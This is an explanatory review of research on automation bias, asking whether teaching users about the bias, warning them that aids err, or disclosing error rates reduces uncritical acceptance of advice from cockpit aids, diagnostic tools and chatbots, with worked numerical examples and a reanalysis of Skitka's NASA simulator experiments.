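# Telling users about automation bias and aid error rates: does it reduce uncritical acceptance?

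## Automation bias, the three kinds of telling, and how success is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to use an automated system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for and weighing other information. The term comes from research on airline cockpits in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft in simulated flights and described the bias as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a rule of thumb). The concern now extends to all decision aids, which are automated systems that give people advice, alerts or answers, such as cockpit monitors, programs that mark suspicious spots on scans, and chatbots.

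The easiest remedy for automation bias is to tell users that the bias exists, that the aid can be wrong, or how often it is wrong. Whether this works depends a good deal on how success is measured.

Automation bias produces two kinds of error. An omission error happens when a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. A commission error happens when a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking it, or despite evidence against it. A spelling checker can lead to both. If it misses "form" where the writer meant "from", and the writer has stopped proofreading because they rely on the checker, the mistake that remains is an omission error. If it suggests "defiantly" for a mistyped "definitely" and the writer accepts it without checking, that is a commission error.

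*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on several years of experiments, describes a flight task. Participants tracked a target with a joystick while watching a set of gauges, and a monitoring aid announced when a gauge entered its red zone. The aid was sometimes wrong. Participants made an omission error if they missed a red gauge that the aid had not announced, and a commission error if they pressed the button when the aid announced a red gauge but the gauge on the screen was in its normal range.

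Whole organisations can make the same mistake. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, cite the UK Post Office's faulty accounting system, which did not use AI and led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people who read its output found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

### Instruction, general warning and error-rate disclosure

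Instruction teaches users that automation bias exists and what errors it causes. It is more about the user than the machine. A typical wording would be: "People tend to rely too much on automated aids. They miss problems that the aid does not report, and they follow its directives even when the instruments contradict them. Keep watching the gauges when the aid reports nothing, and check every directive." Skitka gave one group of participants a briefing with roughly this content, which combined teaching about the bias with an order to verify everything.

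A general warning states that the aid can be wrong, without giving an error rate or naming the cases where errors are likely, for example "The aid is highly reliable, but it can miss problems or give wrong directions." Every participant in Skitka's comparison of training methods heard something like this, including the group with ordinary training. The experiment therefore tested the effect of adding instruction to a warning and could not measure the effect of the warning itself. A disclaimer is a general warning that appears on a chatbot or next to its answers, such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes," the example in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false answers from chatbots.

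Error-rate disclosure gives users a figure for how often an aid is right, such as "The aid is right in 80 cases out of 100." A single figure can mislead. Suppose an aid reads 1,000 scans, of which 10 show a tumour. It flags 9 of those 10, along with 99 of the 990 healthy scans. It has classified 900 scans correctly, so "90% accurate" is true, but only 9 of its 108 flags, about one in twelve, point to a real tumour. This second figure is the predictive value of a flag, the chance that a given flag is correct. Both figures are true of the same aid, but a doctor who knows only the first would sensibly treat a flag very differently from one who knows only the second.

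None of the three messages identifies which answer is wrong. Telling users may fail partly because they can believe the message and still lack the time or means to find the wrong answer.

### Counting both kinds of error

Most early studies counted commission errors. Experimenters planted a known number of wrong directives, six in Skitka's case, and counted how many each participant followed. This count is clear and easy to compare across groups, but it captures only one of the two kinds of error.

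Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right, and over-reliance means accepting advice that is wrong. Over-reliance is nearly the same as commission error, but a user who checks conscientiously, finds nothing against wrong advice and accepts it has over-relied without making a commission error. This could hardly happen in Skitka's task because the participants knew that the gauges were always accurate. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish all of these from trust, which is an attitude. A person may overrule an aid they trust highly, or follow one they distrust because they have nothing better. Lower trust on a questionnaire after a warning is therefore weak evidence about what people will do with the next piece of advice.

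A numerical example shows the difference the second error makes. Suppose an aid advises on 100 cases, each with two options, and is right on 80 of them. Because there are only two options, anyone who rejects wrong advice gets the right answer. An unwarned user accepts 90% of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. A warning lowers that user's acceptance to 70% for right and wrong advice alike. A more discerning user accepts 90% of the right advice but only half of the wrong advice.

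| User | Right advice accepted (of 80) | Commission errors (of 20) | Right advice rejected | Cases right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 90% of everything | 72 | 18 | 8 | 74 |
| Accepts 70% of everything | 56 | 14 | 24 | 62 |
| Accepts 90% of right and 50% of wrong advice | 72 | 10 | 8 | 82 |

Counting only commission errors can't show whether a warning helped. Here they fell from 18 to 14, but the user is right in 12 fewer cases than before. Someone who accepted all the advice would get 80 cases right, more than either of the first two users. Only the discerning user does better than the aid alone.

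In the example, each percentage point cut from acceptance of right advice loses 0.8 of a case, and each point cut from acceptance of wrong advice gains 0.2. A warning therefore helps only if it cuts acceptance of wrong advice by more than four times as many points as it cuts acceptance of right advice. An indiscriminate warning does more harm when the aid is more accurate, and for an aid that is right 95 times in 100, the ratio must exceed 19 to 1.

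That calculation weights the two errors equally, but sometimes one is worse. If a commission error means shutting down a healthy engine and rejecting a correct alert means a short delay, you may prefer a pilot who has been warned. The warning here prevented 4 commission errors but led to 16 extra rejections of correct advice, so it is worth having if a commission error does more than four times the damage of a wrong rejection.

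Psychologists separate the two changes with signal detection theory. Let H be the share of right advice that a user accepts and F the share of wrong advice they accept. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z turns a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. Response bias, the general willingness to accept advice, is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], and a more negative c means readier acceptance. The user who accepts 90% of everything has a d′ of 0 and a c of −1.28. After the warning, c rises to −0.52 but d′ is still 0, so the user accepts less advice but is no better at telling right from wrong. The discerning user has a d′ of 1.28 and a c of −0.64. Ideally, telling users about automation bias would raise d′, though a shift in c can also be worthwhile where commission errors do the most harm.

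### What experiments can observe

H and F are harder to work out for real people than in the table, because a person who agrees with the aid may have reached the same answer alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual measures. Agreement is the share of cases in which the final answer matches the advice, so it includes cases in which the person would have given the same answer without the aid. Switch fraction is the share of cases in which a person gives up a first answer to adopt the advice. For numerical estimates, weight of advice measures how far a person moves from a first guess toward the advice. Someone who first guesses 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway, a weight of 0.5.

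The last two require participants to give a first answer before they see the advice. If the first answer is wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance and not switching is under-reliance. If the first answer is right and the advice wrong, switching is over-reliance. If the first answer already matches the advice, reliance cannot be inferred, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Most of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked for a first answer. Doing so probably changes the behavior being measured, because it gives people something to compare the advice with, whereas many users of real aids read the advice before they have formed a view.

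Studies that count both over-reliance and under-reliance do not always find that over-reliance is the more common error. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgments, on matters from skin lesions to deepfakes. When the advice contradicted a person's own view, people adopted correct advice in only 34% of cases and rejected wrong advice in 80%. Correct advice that contradicted the person's view made up 21% of all cases, and wrong advice that did so made up 13%. People therefore rejected correct advice in about 14 of every 100 cases and adopted wrong advice in fewer than 3. Berger and colleagues conclude that people are poor at telling correct advice from wrong advice and also use too little advice. In settings like these, a warning that makes people more reluctant to accept any advice reduces the rarer error and increases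 the more common one. These figures describe people who have formed their own view, and they do not carry over to people who have stopped forming one.

Reliance rates can also have different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams who answered quiz questions with the help of two AI systems, reports under-reliance in 3.9% of the cases where the AI could have helped and over-reliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans had started out right. These averages also hide large variation, with under-reliance rising to 64.5% when one of the two systems confirmed a team's wrong answer.

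All of these measures are harder to apply to chatbots. A four-paragraph answer can be right in three paragraphs and wrong in the fourth, and a user can accept the argument but reject the conclusion. Influence also builds up over several turns, so there may be no single moment of acceptance to record. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the chatbot's text remains in the user's final draft and, for questions without a correct answer, whether the user got what they wanted. Rejecting a chatbot's wrong answer also helps less than it would in a task with two options, because the user still has to find the right one.

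### Doubt, verification and reliance

Suppose a patient who takes a blood thinner asks a clinic's chatbot whether she may take ibuprofen, and the chatbot wrongly answers yes. Blanchard and colleagues separate four steps in how she might respond. She may doubt the answer (scepticism) and check it against another source before acting on it (attempted verification). The check may reveal the error (successful verification), or she may read the wrong paragraph of the leaflet and be reassured. If she then takes the tablet because of the chatbot's answer, that is reliance. These steps don't always go together, since people can doubt an answer and still follow it, or reject it without checking.

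A warning acts mainly on the first step, and its effect can shrink at each later one. In an invented example, a warning makes 60% of users doubt a wrong answer, half of those users check it, and 70% of those who check find the error, so about one user in five catches it. A study that recorded only final decisions would show a small effect but not whether users had ignored the warning, doubted the answer without checking it, or checked it badly, and these failures need different remedies.

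Of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table, nearly all measured reliance, six looked at verification and two at scepticism. Measuring reliance alone can miss uncritical acceptance, because a person who accepts correct advice without checking it scores perfectly on appropriate reliance until the aid is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore want experimenters to log whether users open the sources and what follow-up questions they ask.

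### The available evidence and its weak points

Simulator experiments on instruction have the advantages of random assignment, planted errors and instruments that are always right, but they don't closely resemble real work. Many participants were students with a few minutes of practice, and each participant saw only a handful of planted errors.

Experiments can test whether people use a stated accuracy figure sensibly, because the experimenter sets the aid's error rate in advance. Outside the laboratory, the error rate changes with the mix of cases, and a chatbot that takes questions on any subject has no single rate to disclose.

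In experiments that stress the risk of error or urge scepticism, participants may reject the aid's advice because they think the researchers want them to. These are also the studies in which counting only over-reliance is most likely to overstate the benefit of the warning.

Disclaimer experiments test the kind of system most people now use, but participants see the notice knowing they are in a study, whereas regular users may have scrolled past the same line hundreds of times. More broadly, of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used novices and 7 used simulated AI instead of a working system.

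Studies of doctors and lawyers involve expertise and real stakes. Professional training usually combines a warning about errors with practice in using the tool, so its effect is hard to attribute to the warning. Court records of invented citations include only the lawyers who were caught and leave out those who heeded a warning and checked.

Product notices and legal rules show what companies and legislators have decided users should be told. A notice can satisfy a regulator even if no one has measured whether it changes what users do.

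## Why telling people might work, and why it might not

Psychologists tried to talk people out of biased judgment well before anyone studied automation bias, and at first they had little success. Baruch Fischhoff reviewed these attempts in his chapter *Debiasing* (1982) and compared them to destructive testing, in which engineers load a design until it fails. If a remedy overcomes a bias, people judge better and researchers learn something about what sustained the bias.

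*Debiasing Through Observational Learning* lists Fischhoff's four remedies for bias, from least to most laborious: warning people that a bias is possible, describing the direction in which it pushes judgment, giving feedback on people's judgments, and training them with extensive coaching. Instruction about automation bias covers the first two, since it teaches people that they lean toward accepting an aid's output. A general warning such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" barely covers the first, because it describes the chatbot and not the user's habits. A stated error rate doesn't fit any of the four, because it is a fact about the aid, and users must work out for themselves what to do with it.

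Warnings alone had a poor record. In *A Little Learning*, Fischhoff and Slovic (1978) ran eight experiments on people's confidence in various judgments. Participants were overconfident almost without exception, even after a warning that the tasks were difficult.

More extensive training has worked better. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested a single training session, either a video or a computer game, on biases such as confirmation bias (favouring evidence that supports what one already thinks). The videos reduced the measured biases by at least 19% immediately, and the games by at least 32%. Two months later, the reductions were still at least 19% for the videos and 24% for the games. The games, which added personal feedback and practice, had larger effects than the videos.

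Some of this carries over to settings without reminders. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, 290 graduate students took a short training session against confirmation bias either before or after an unannounced business case, depending on their timetable. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. Students trained beforehand were 19% less likely to choose the inferior solution that fitted the initial hypothesis. Neither study dealt with automation bias, but the videos are a fair stand-in for good instruction, so there is some reason to think instruction can work when it is more than a sentence.

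### What a person needs in order to correct a bias

Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke proposed in 1994 that people can correct a biased judgment only if they are aware that the bias has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their response to correct it. This list follows the restatement by Wilson, Houston and colleagues (1996) in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects*.

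Wilson and colleagues tested how far a warning could meet these conditions, using anchoring, the influence of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. They asked 408 students, none of whom claimed to know much about the subject, to estimate how many physicians the local phone book listed. Most first copied down an ID number and said whether it was larger or smaller than the number of physicians. Some of these students also got a warning. The vaguest warning was that a number in one's head can influence later answers. Other versions added that large numbers push answers up, or that this particular ID number might do so. The timing of the warning ranged from before the students saw the number to after they had given an estimate.

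No version of the warning worked. Every group that saw a number gave higher estimates than the control group, which averaged 219, and no warned group differed reliably from the unwarned one. Students warned only after answering lowered their average from 745, but it was still too high.

One group got a deliberately false warning that large numbers make people guess too low. Its average guess was 641, against roughly 490 to 540 in three groups that got the true warning before making the comparison. People apparently tried to correct in whatever direction the experimenters named, but had to guess by how much. They may instead have been trying to please the experimenters, though Wilson and colleagues doubt it because the answers were anonymous.

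The warnings changed what students thought about other people's susceptibility to the ID number, but not how they rated their own. Students who reported no influence still averaged 365. In a smaller experiment, offering a prize for the most accurate answer did not reduce the anchoring effect, although students trying for the prize thought they had been less influenced than others.

Results for other biases have been less uniform. Wilson and Brekke's 1994 survey of such studies, which Bet On It's *Overcoming Bias* quotes, found that awareness sometimes removed a bias, sometimes led people to correct too little or too much, and sometimes changed nothing. In some experiments, for example, people had kindness on their minds for an irrelevant reason. This normally leads people to rate a stranger as kinder than they otherwise would, but those who realised why kindness was on their minds often overcorrected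 and rated the stranger as less kind. The equivalent with decision aids is a user who hears about automation bias and starts rejecting correct advice.

The anchoring result doesn't transfer directly to cockpits, because a student guessing the number of physicians has nothing to check the guess against. The student can correct it only by estimating how far the ID number moved it and subtracting that amount. A pilot who reads a working gauge doesn't need to know how strongly the aid biased her. Telling people about automation bias should therefore work best when a reliable second source is within reach and the message directs them to it. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject, with no other source open, is in much the same position as the students.

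### Trust that matches the aid

Another line of thought starts from trust, which Lee and See (2004) define in *Trust in Automation* as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. People who trust an aid too much rely on it beyond its abilities. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People can also trust an aid too little and leave a good one unused, as when some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers.

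Lee and See use three terms to describe how well trust fits an aid's real abilities. Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches the aid's capability. Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability, so a person with poor resolution trusts a mediocre aid nearly as much as an excellent one. Specificity is whether a person trusts particular functions of the aid or the aid as a whole.

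Suppose a program reads chest scans very well and hand X-rays badly. A warning that it can be wrong lowers a doctor's trust in both kinds of reading, though only the hand readings deserve less trust. An overall accuracy figure may bring average trust to the right level, but the doctor will still trust the program too much on hands and too little on chests. Only a message that gives the two rates separately improves the specificity of the doctor's trust. On this account, the content of the message matters more than its forcefulness, and a vague warning about a good aid can make trust less accurate.

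Better trust doesn't guarantee better reliance, however. Lee and See describe trust as part of a sequence from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and circumstances can keep an intention from becoming behaviour. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

### Noticed, understood, believed, acted on

A message can't affect users' trust or behavior unless they notice it, understand it and believe it.

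Different kinds of telling are weak at different steps. Users can easily overlook a short line under a chat window, whereas a briefing before a simulator session is hard to miss. "Can make mistakes" is easy to read but too vague to be useful, since it could describe an aid that fails once a year or once an hour. A percentage is more exact, but people may not know what it is a percentage of. The anchoring experiments suggest that people will accept that a bias exists but believe they are exempt from it. Users may find an error rate easier to believe, because they can accept a fact about a machine without admitting anything about themselves.

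In Skitka's first study for NASA, telling people seems to have worked for the first three steps. Half of 80 students flew the simulated task with the monitoring aid, after hearing that it was not completely reliable. Afterwards, nearly all of them recalled that the aid was fallible, and they thought about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%. Yet Skitka reports that they followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong directives, with 23% following all six and only one participant following none.

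The students gave those estimates at the end, after eight trials with an aid that sometimes failed, so they may have trusted it more while they were flying. As in Skitka's comparison of training methods, everyone who used the aid heard the warning, so the study can't rule out that it prevented some errors. But because the students had been warned, not knowing that the aid could err can't explain why they followed so many wrong directives.

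### Not looking, or looking and discounting

Commission errors have two rival explanations. One is that people never look at the other information, which Skitka calls a short-circuited analysis. The other is that people notice the contrary evidence but give it less weight than the aid's output. For example, a user might see that a gauge reads normal and conclude that the aid must have picked up something the gauge missed.

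The evidence on this comes mostly from a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something fails, an aid announces a diagnosis, and participants can test it by clicking open the relevant readings, usually two to four, each visible for ten seconds. Experimenters can therefore see which readings each participant checked. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises two earlier studies of this type, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Those participants had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly, and only a minority of those who had opened every necessary reading made the error. Participants chose whether to check, so those who checked may also have been more careful people. Still, the pattern suggests that people follow wrong diagnoses mainly because they don't check the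 readings.

Failing to check the aid doesn't explain every case. Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. When the aid was wrong, pilots tended to follow it even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, which they could notice without opening a reading. From their own experiments, Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may also sometimes open the right reading but fail to take in what it shows, which they compare to looking without seeing.

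Instruction should help most when the problem is that people don't look. "Check the gauge before you press the button" describes something people can do at will, without admitting or measuring any bias. Checking also helps them tell good advice from bad, because the gauge reading matches the aid's advice when the advice is right and contradicts it when the advice is wrong. In signal detection terms, checking raises sensitivity (d′).

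People who check the gauge but discount what they see gain little from being told to check again. They need a reason to give the gauge more weight, and facts about reliability provide one more directly than facts about human psychology. A user who knows that the gauge is always right and the aid is right 94% of the time has no good reason to side with the aid when the two disagree. But Skitka's students knew the gauges were always right and still followed most of the wrong directives, which is another hint that many of them weren't looking. People who open a reading without taking it in probably won't benefit from either message and may need a change in procedure, such as having to write the value down.

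Seeing an aid fail may reduce uncritical acceptance in a way that being told about its errors cannot. In the life-support studies, participants who had never seen the aid fail during training were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without verifying them, and Manzey and colleagues found that an aid's failures affected people more strongly than a run of successes. This fits Fischhoff's list, where feedback comes after warning.

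### What a rational user does with an error rate

So far the assumption has been that a well-informed user would accept less advice. Often that is wrong. Suppose an aid is right with probability p, the user working alone is right with probability q, and nothing marks the cases in which the aid is wrong. If the user accepts a randomly chosen share a of the advice and relies on their own judgment for the rest, the expected share of correct answers is

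a × p + (1 − a) × q.

This is linear in a, so the best choice is always at one end. The user should accept everything when p is greater than q and ignore the aid when q is greater.

People who hear that an aid is right 80% of the time may feel that they ought to accept about 80% of its advice, but this mistake lowers their accuracy. In a task with two options, rejecting the advice means choosing the other option, which is right only when the aid is wrong. Accepting a random 80% of the advice therefore makes them right 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), compared with 80% if they accept all of it.

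Users can make more errors if they reject an aid's advice whenever it contradicts their own view. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and a user 70% of the time, with independent errors and two options. They will disagree in 38 cases out of 100, and the aid will be right in 24 of those, so the user should still accept its advice. Berger and colleagues found that people did roughly the reverse, adopting only about a third of the correct advice that contradicted them.

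Knowing an aid's error rate helps people who can tell when their own judgment is more accurate than the aid's. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time on every kind of case, and a user feels 90% sure of the answer in a quarter of them. If the user is right in 90% of those cases, trusting their own judgment there and the aid elsewhere gives them 82.5% accuracy overall. If they are right in only 70% of those cases, their overall accuracy is 77.5%, lower than the 80% they would get by always accepting the aid's answer. Fischhoff and Slovic's participants were overconfident even after a warning, so they would have done worse with this strategy than by always accepting the aid's answer.

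Learning an aid's error rate often shouldn't change how people use it. If a user who is right 70% of the time alone believed that the aid was 99% accurate and learns that the true figure is 85%, the best policy is still to accept its advice. So an experiment that finds no drop in acceptance after such a disclosure hasn't shown that participants ignored it.

### When checking pays

All of this assumes that the user can only accept or reject. Usually there is a third choice, which is to check. A check is worth making when

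error rate × chance that the check catches the error × loss from an uncaught error > cost of the check.

The relevant error rate is the chance that this particular answer is wrong. For an alarm, that chance depends on the alarm's predictive value and can be very different from the aid's overall error rate.

Suppose a check costs $3 and catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $100. At an error rate of 5%, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × $100 = $4 on average, which is more than it costs. At 2%, it saves only $1.60. Checking breaks even at an error rate of 3.75%.

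| Error rate | Average saving from a check | Worth checking? | Errors that get through per 100 answers | Total cost per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | Yes | 2 | 500 |
| 5% | 4 | Yes | 1 | 400 |
| 2% | 1.6 | No | 2 | 200 |
| 1% | 0.8 | No | 1 | 100 |

When the aid's error rate falls from 5% to 2%, twice as many errors get through, because a sensible user stops checking. The user is still better off, since the total loss halves. Honestly telling users that an aid is wrong only 2% of the time can therefore increase uncritical acceptance, and as aids improve, honest figures will more often fall below the point where checking is worthwhile. Counting only commission errors would make this look like poor judgment by the user.

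A problem arises when the person who checks the aid isn't the person harmed by its errors. If a doctor does all the work of checking but feels only 40 of every 100 units of harm an error does to the patient, the doctor's break-even error rate is about 9.4%. At a true error rate of 5%, the patient would want the check, but the doctor would have no reason of their own to make it. Telling the doctor the true rate doesn't help here, and may give them a respectable reason to skip the check.

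The effect of a message also depends on what users already believe. A user who thinks a chatbot never makes mistakes should check more after almost any warning. The students in Skitka's study believed that about 18% of the aid's directives were wrong when 6% were, so a truthful figure would have given them less reason to check. Glancing at an accurate gauge takes so little effort that it might have been worthwhile at either rate, although the students were flying a simulation for course credit and had little to lose by a mistake.

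Instruction that teaches people where an aid's errors tend to show can also help them catch more errors when they check, which makes checking worthwhile at a lower error rate. With these numbers, though, reducing the cost of a check has a larger effect. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% lowers the break-even error rate from 3.75% to about 3.2%, while cutting the cost of a check from 3 to 1 lowers it to 1.25%, so that checking is worthwhile even when the aid errs 2% of the time. Cutting the cost is a change to the task, which Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016), following Fischhoff, distinguish from attempts to improve the person through training, knowledge and tools.

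A more specific message can provide part of the same benefit. Suppose an aid's overall error rate is 2%, but one answer in ten belongs to a type that is wrong 11% of the time, and the rest are wrong 1% of the time. Users who know only the overall rate should check nothing, and 2 errors per 100 answers get through. Users who know which type is risky should check only those 10 answers, and about 1.1 errors get through.

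## Simulator experiments that taught people about automation bias

Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, studied automation bias in simulated flight in the 1990s with Kathleen Mosier, Mark Burdick and other colleagues. Two of their experiments are directly relevant to whether telling people helps. One recorded how people used an aid after hearing that it could fail, and the other compared a briefing about automation bias with two plainer briefings.

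### What warned students did with an imperfect aid

The first experiment tested 80 students, half of whom had a monitoring aid. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The eight flights contained 100 events in total, such as a gauge entering its red zone or the aircraft's symbol passing a marked point on a map. The aid handled 88 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive at the other six.

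The students with the aid, who knew it could fail, followed 3.92 of the six wrong directives on average. They also missed 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce. Students without an aid missed only 0.18 of the same six, so the events weren't hard to notice. The experimenters counted any response, even a wrong one, as noticing, so a miss means the student didn't respond.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) cited the gap between the two groups as cause for alarm about modern cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better over the whole session.

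| Type of event | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Aid failed to announce the event (6) | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive (6) | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Skitka gives the top and bottom rows. The middle rows follow from the error counts, except the "about 6", which is the total minus the other rows.

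With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled well and about six fewer on the events it got wrong. A student who only followed the aid would have scored 88, so the students' own monitoring added a net gain of less than one correct response. They could have done much better, since every gauge was on the screen. But if a message had led them to stop using the aid altogether, they would have given about five fewer correct responses.

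Although the students underrated the aid on average, those who gave higher estimates of its share of wrong directives followed fewer wrong directives (r = −0.44). Skitka's text states the opposite, that students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, apparently because it treats a higher estimated failure rate as higher reliability. Because the students gave their estimates after the flights, the correlation may only mean that those who had noticed the aid's errors remembered more failures.

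Two other attitudes correlated more strongly with commission errors. Students followed more wrong directives if they agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map (r = 0.66) or that it made their responses more accurate (r = 0.59). The second belief was true on average, as the table shows. A warning that the aid can fail contradicts neither attitude, since a person can accept that an aid sometimes errs and still rely on it to watch the gauges.

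### Three briefings for 96 crews

In earlier experiments, Skitka and her colleagues told participants that they could check the aid's directives, but not that they had to. Their next experiment tested whether telling participants they must check, or explaining automation bias to them, would work better.

It used 144 students, who formed 48 pairs and 48 one-person crews. Every crew heard the same kind of general warning as the students in the first experiment. After that the briefings differed:

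- The ordinary briefing added that crews could check directives against the gauges and map.
- The verification briefing added that crews must check every directive in this way.
- The bias briefing explained that people tend to over-rely on decision aids when they have them, described omission and commission errors, and taught crews how to prevent both, by watching the gauges even when the aid reported nothing and by checking its directives. It also ordered crews to check every directive.

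Half of the crews in each group also saw the word "Verify" on the screen with every directive.

In the pairs, one student flew and pressed all the buttons. The other shared responsibility for monitoring and worked through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Earlier research suggested that a second person could either help or hurt performance, because people often perform better in company but also slack off when they share a task. Skitka cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which groups of three made more than twice as many errors on a vigilance task as people working alone.

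The crews had five minutes of practice and then flew four flights, which again included six unannounced events and six wrong directives.

| Briefing | Wrong directives followed (of 6) | Standard deviation | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: crews could check | 3.84 | 1.61 | 64% |
| Verification: crews must check | 3.31 | 2.12 | 55% |
| Bias: crews must check, plus teaching about the bias | 2.59 | 1.72 | 43% |

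Crews given the bias briefing made about a third fewer commission errors than crews given the ordinary briefing. The ordinary group's error rate of 64% was close to the 65% in the first experiment, where students also heard only that the aid could fail, so the baseline rate appears to be stable.

Neither a second crew member nor the "Verify" prompt made a detectable difference to commission errors. The prompt appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't indicate which ones to doubt. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and the briefing, the prompt and crew size made little difference to them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in 2000 as *Automation bias and errors*, which also concluded that training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

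### Teaching about the bias or ordering people to check

The crews who learned about automation bias were also ordered to check everything, so comparing them with the crews who received the ordinary briefing measures the combined effect of the teaching and the order. Comparing the bias briefing with the verification briefing isolates the effect of the teaching, and that gap is smaller (2.59 errors against 3.31, a difference of 0.72).

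Skitka reports that this gap was statistically significant, but the report's own numbers don't support that. The report gives an F of 12.80 for the test of the three briefings, where F compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. With 32 crews per briefing, the printed averages and standard deviations give an F of about 3.8. The between-group part of the calculation is about 12.6, so that number may have been printed as F by mistake. F could be as high as 12.80 only if crew size, the prompt and the order of flights explained most of the variation within each group, and Skitka found that none of them had an effect.

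An F of 3.8 is still enough to say that the briefings differed. What changes is which differences are secure. These are the three comparisons, with 95% confidence intervals worked out from the printed averages and standard deviations:

| Comparison | Fewer commission errors (of 6) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bias briefing against ordinary | 1.25 | 0.4 to 2.1 |
| Bias briefing against verification | 0.72 | −0.25 to 1.7 |
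| Verification briefing against ordinary | 0.53 | −0.4 to 1.5 |

Only the first interval excludes zero, and only that comparison would pass the Tukey test that Skitka used, which adjusts for comparing several pairs of groups. So teaching and orders together reduced commission errors, but it is unclear how much of the reduction came from the teaching. The report's claim that the order to check had no impact is also too strong, since the data are compatible with the order preventing one wrong action in six.

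A fourth group that learned about the bias but wasn't ordered to check would have helped to settle this. The averages are consistent with the order helping a little and the explanation helping a little more, but one of the two may have done nothing.

An explanation could matter. Crews who had been ordered to check the gauges still followed more than half of the wrong directives, even though the order was simple and the gauges were in plain view. Perhaps people easily drop a rule given without a reason once the tracking task gets busy and the aid has been right ten times in a row. The bias briefing gave a reason and described exactly when the rule would matter, which is when the aid recommends an action and the gauge shows no need for one.

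Another of Skitka's experiments supports the idea that the problem is getting people to look at other sources of information. Seventy students read about a pilot who hears a bang and smells smoke. The on-board computer reports a fire in engine 1 and recommends shutting it down, while the gauges indicate that engine 1 is normal and engine 2 is failing. The students chose between the engines 18 times, with different stated reliabilities for each source, such as 50% for the computer and 80% for the gauges. Most followed whichever source was more reliable, and when the two were equally reliable they had no significant preference for the computer. Some individuals favoured the computer and others the gauges, but these preferences cancelled out.

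These students had the conflicting information on paper, with no joystick to hold and no time pressure. That suggests commission errors come mainly from not looking, rather than from looking and then discounting what is seen. This explanation partly fits the crew experiment, because both stricter briefings told people to look, but it doesn't explain why so many crews with those briefings still didn't look.

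### Why omission errors did not fall

The bias briefing explained omission errors as fully as commission errors and told crews how to avoid both. One likely reason for the different results is that a wrong directive arrives at a particular moment, which can remind a person to check, while an unannounced event gives no such cue. To catch one, a crew has to keep scanning four gauges and a map for the whole flight while one of them follows a moving target with a joystick. Instructing crews to do this doesn't increase the attention they have available.

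The experiment was also unlikely to detect a modest reduction in omission errors, so its result doesn't rule one out. About half of the participants made no omission errors, so only the other half could improve. Given how much the counts varied, groups of 32 crews could reliably reveal only a large effect, a fall of about 1.3 errors from an average of 1.85. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a briefing that prevented a third of omission errors, as the bias briefing did for commission errors.

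The report also doesn't give the number of correct directives that crews in each group rejected or acted on too late. Crews who checked properly had no reason to reject correct directives, since the gauges would have confirmed them, but checking could still have made them respond too late. In the first experiment, 88 of 100 events came with correct support from the aid, and a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded. If slower responses made crews miss two more of those 88 events, that would cancel out the 1.25 commission errors that the bias briefing prevented.

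### Professional pilots

Results from students with five minutes of practice are weak evidence about airline crews, who have thousands of hours with cockpit automation and their own habits of cross-checking. Mosier and colleagues had already tested professional pilots, flying alone, in scenarios with opportunities for both kinds of error. In parallel with the student-crew study, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a simulator study with two-person crews of pilots. According to Skitka, automation bias remained a problem in these crews too.

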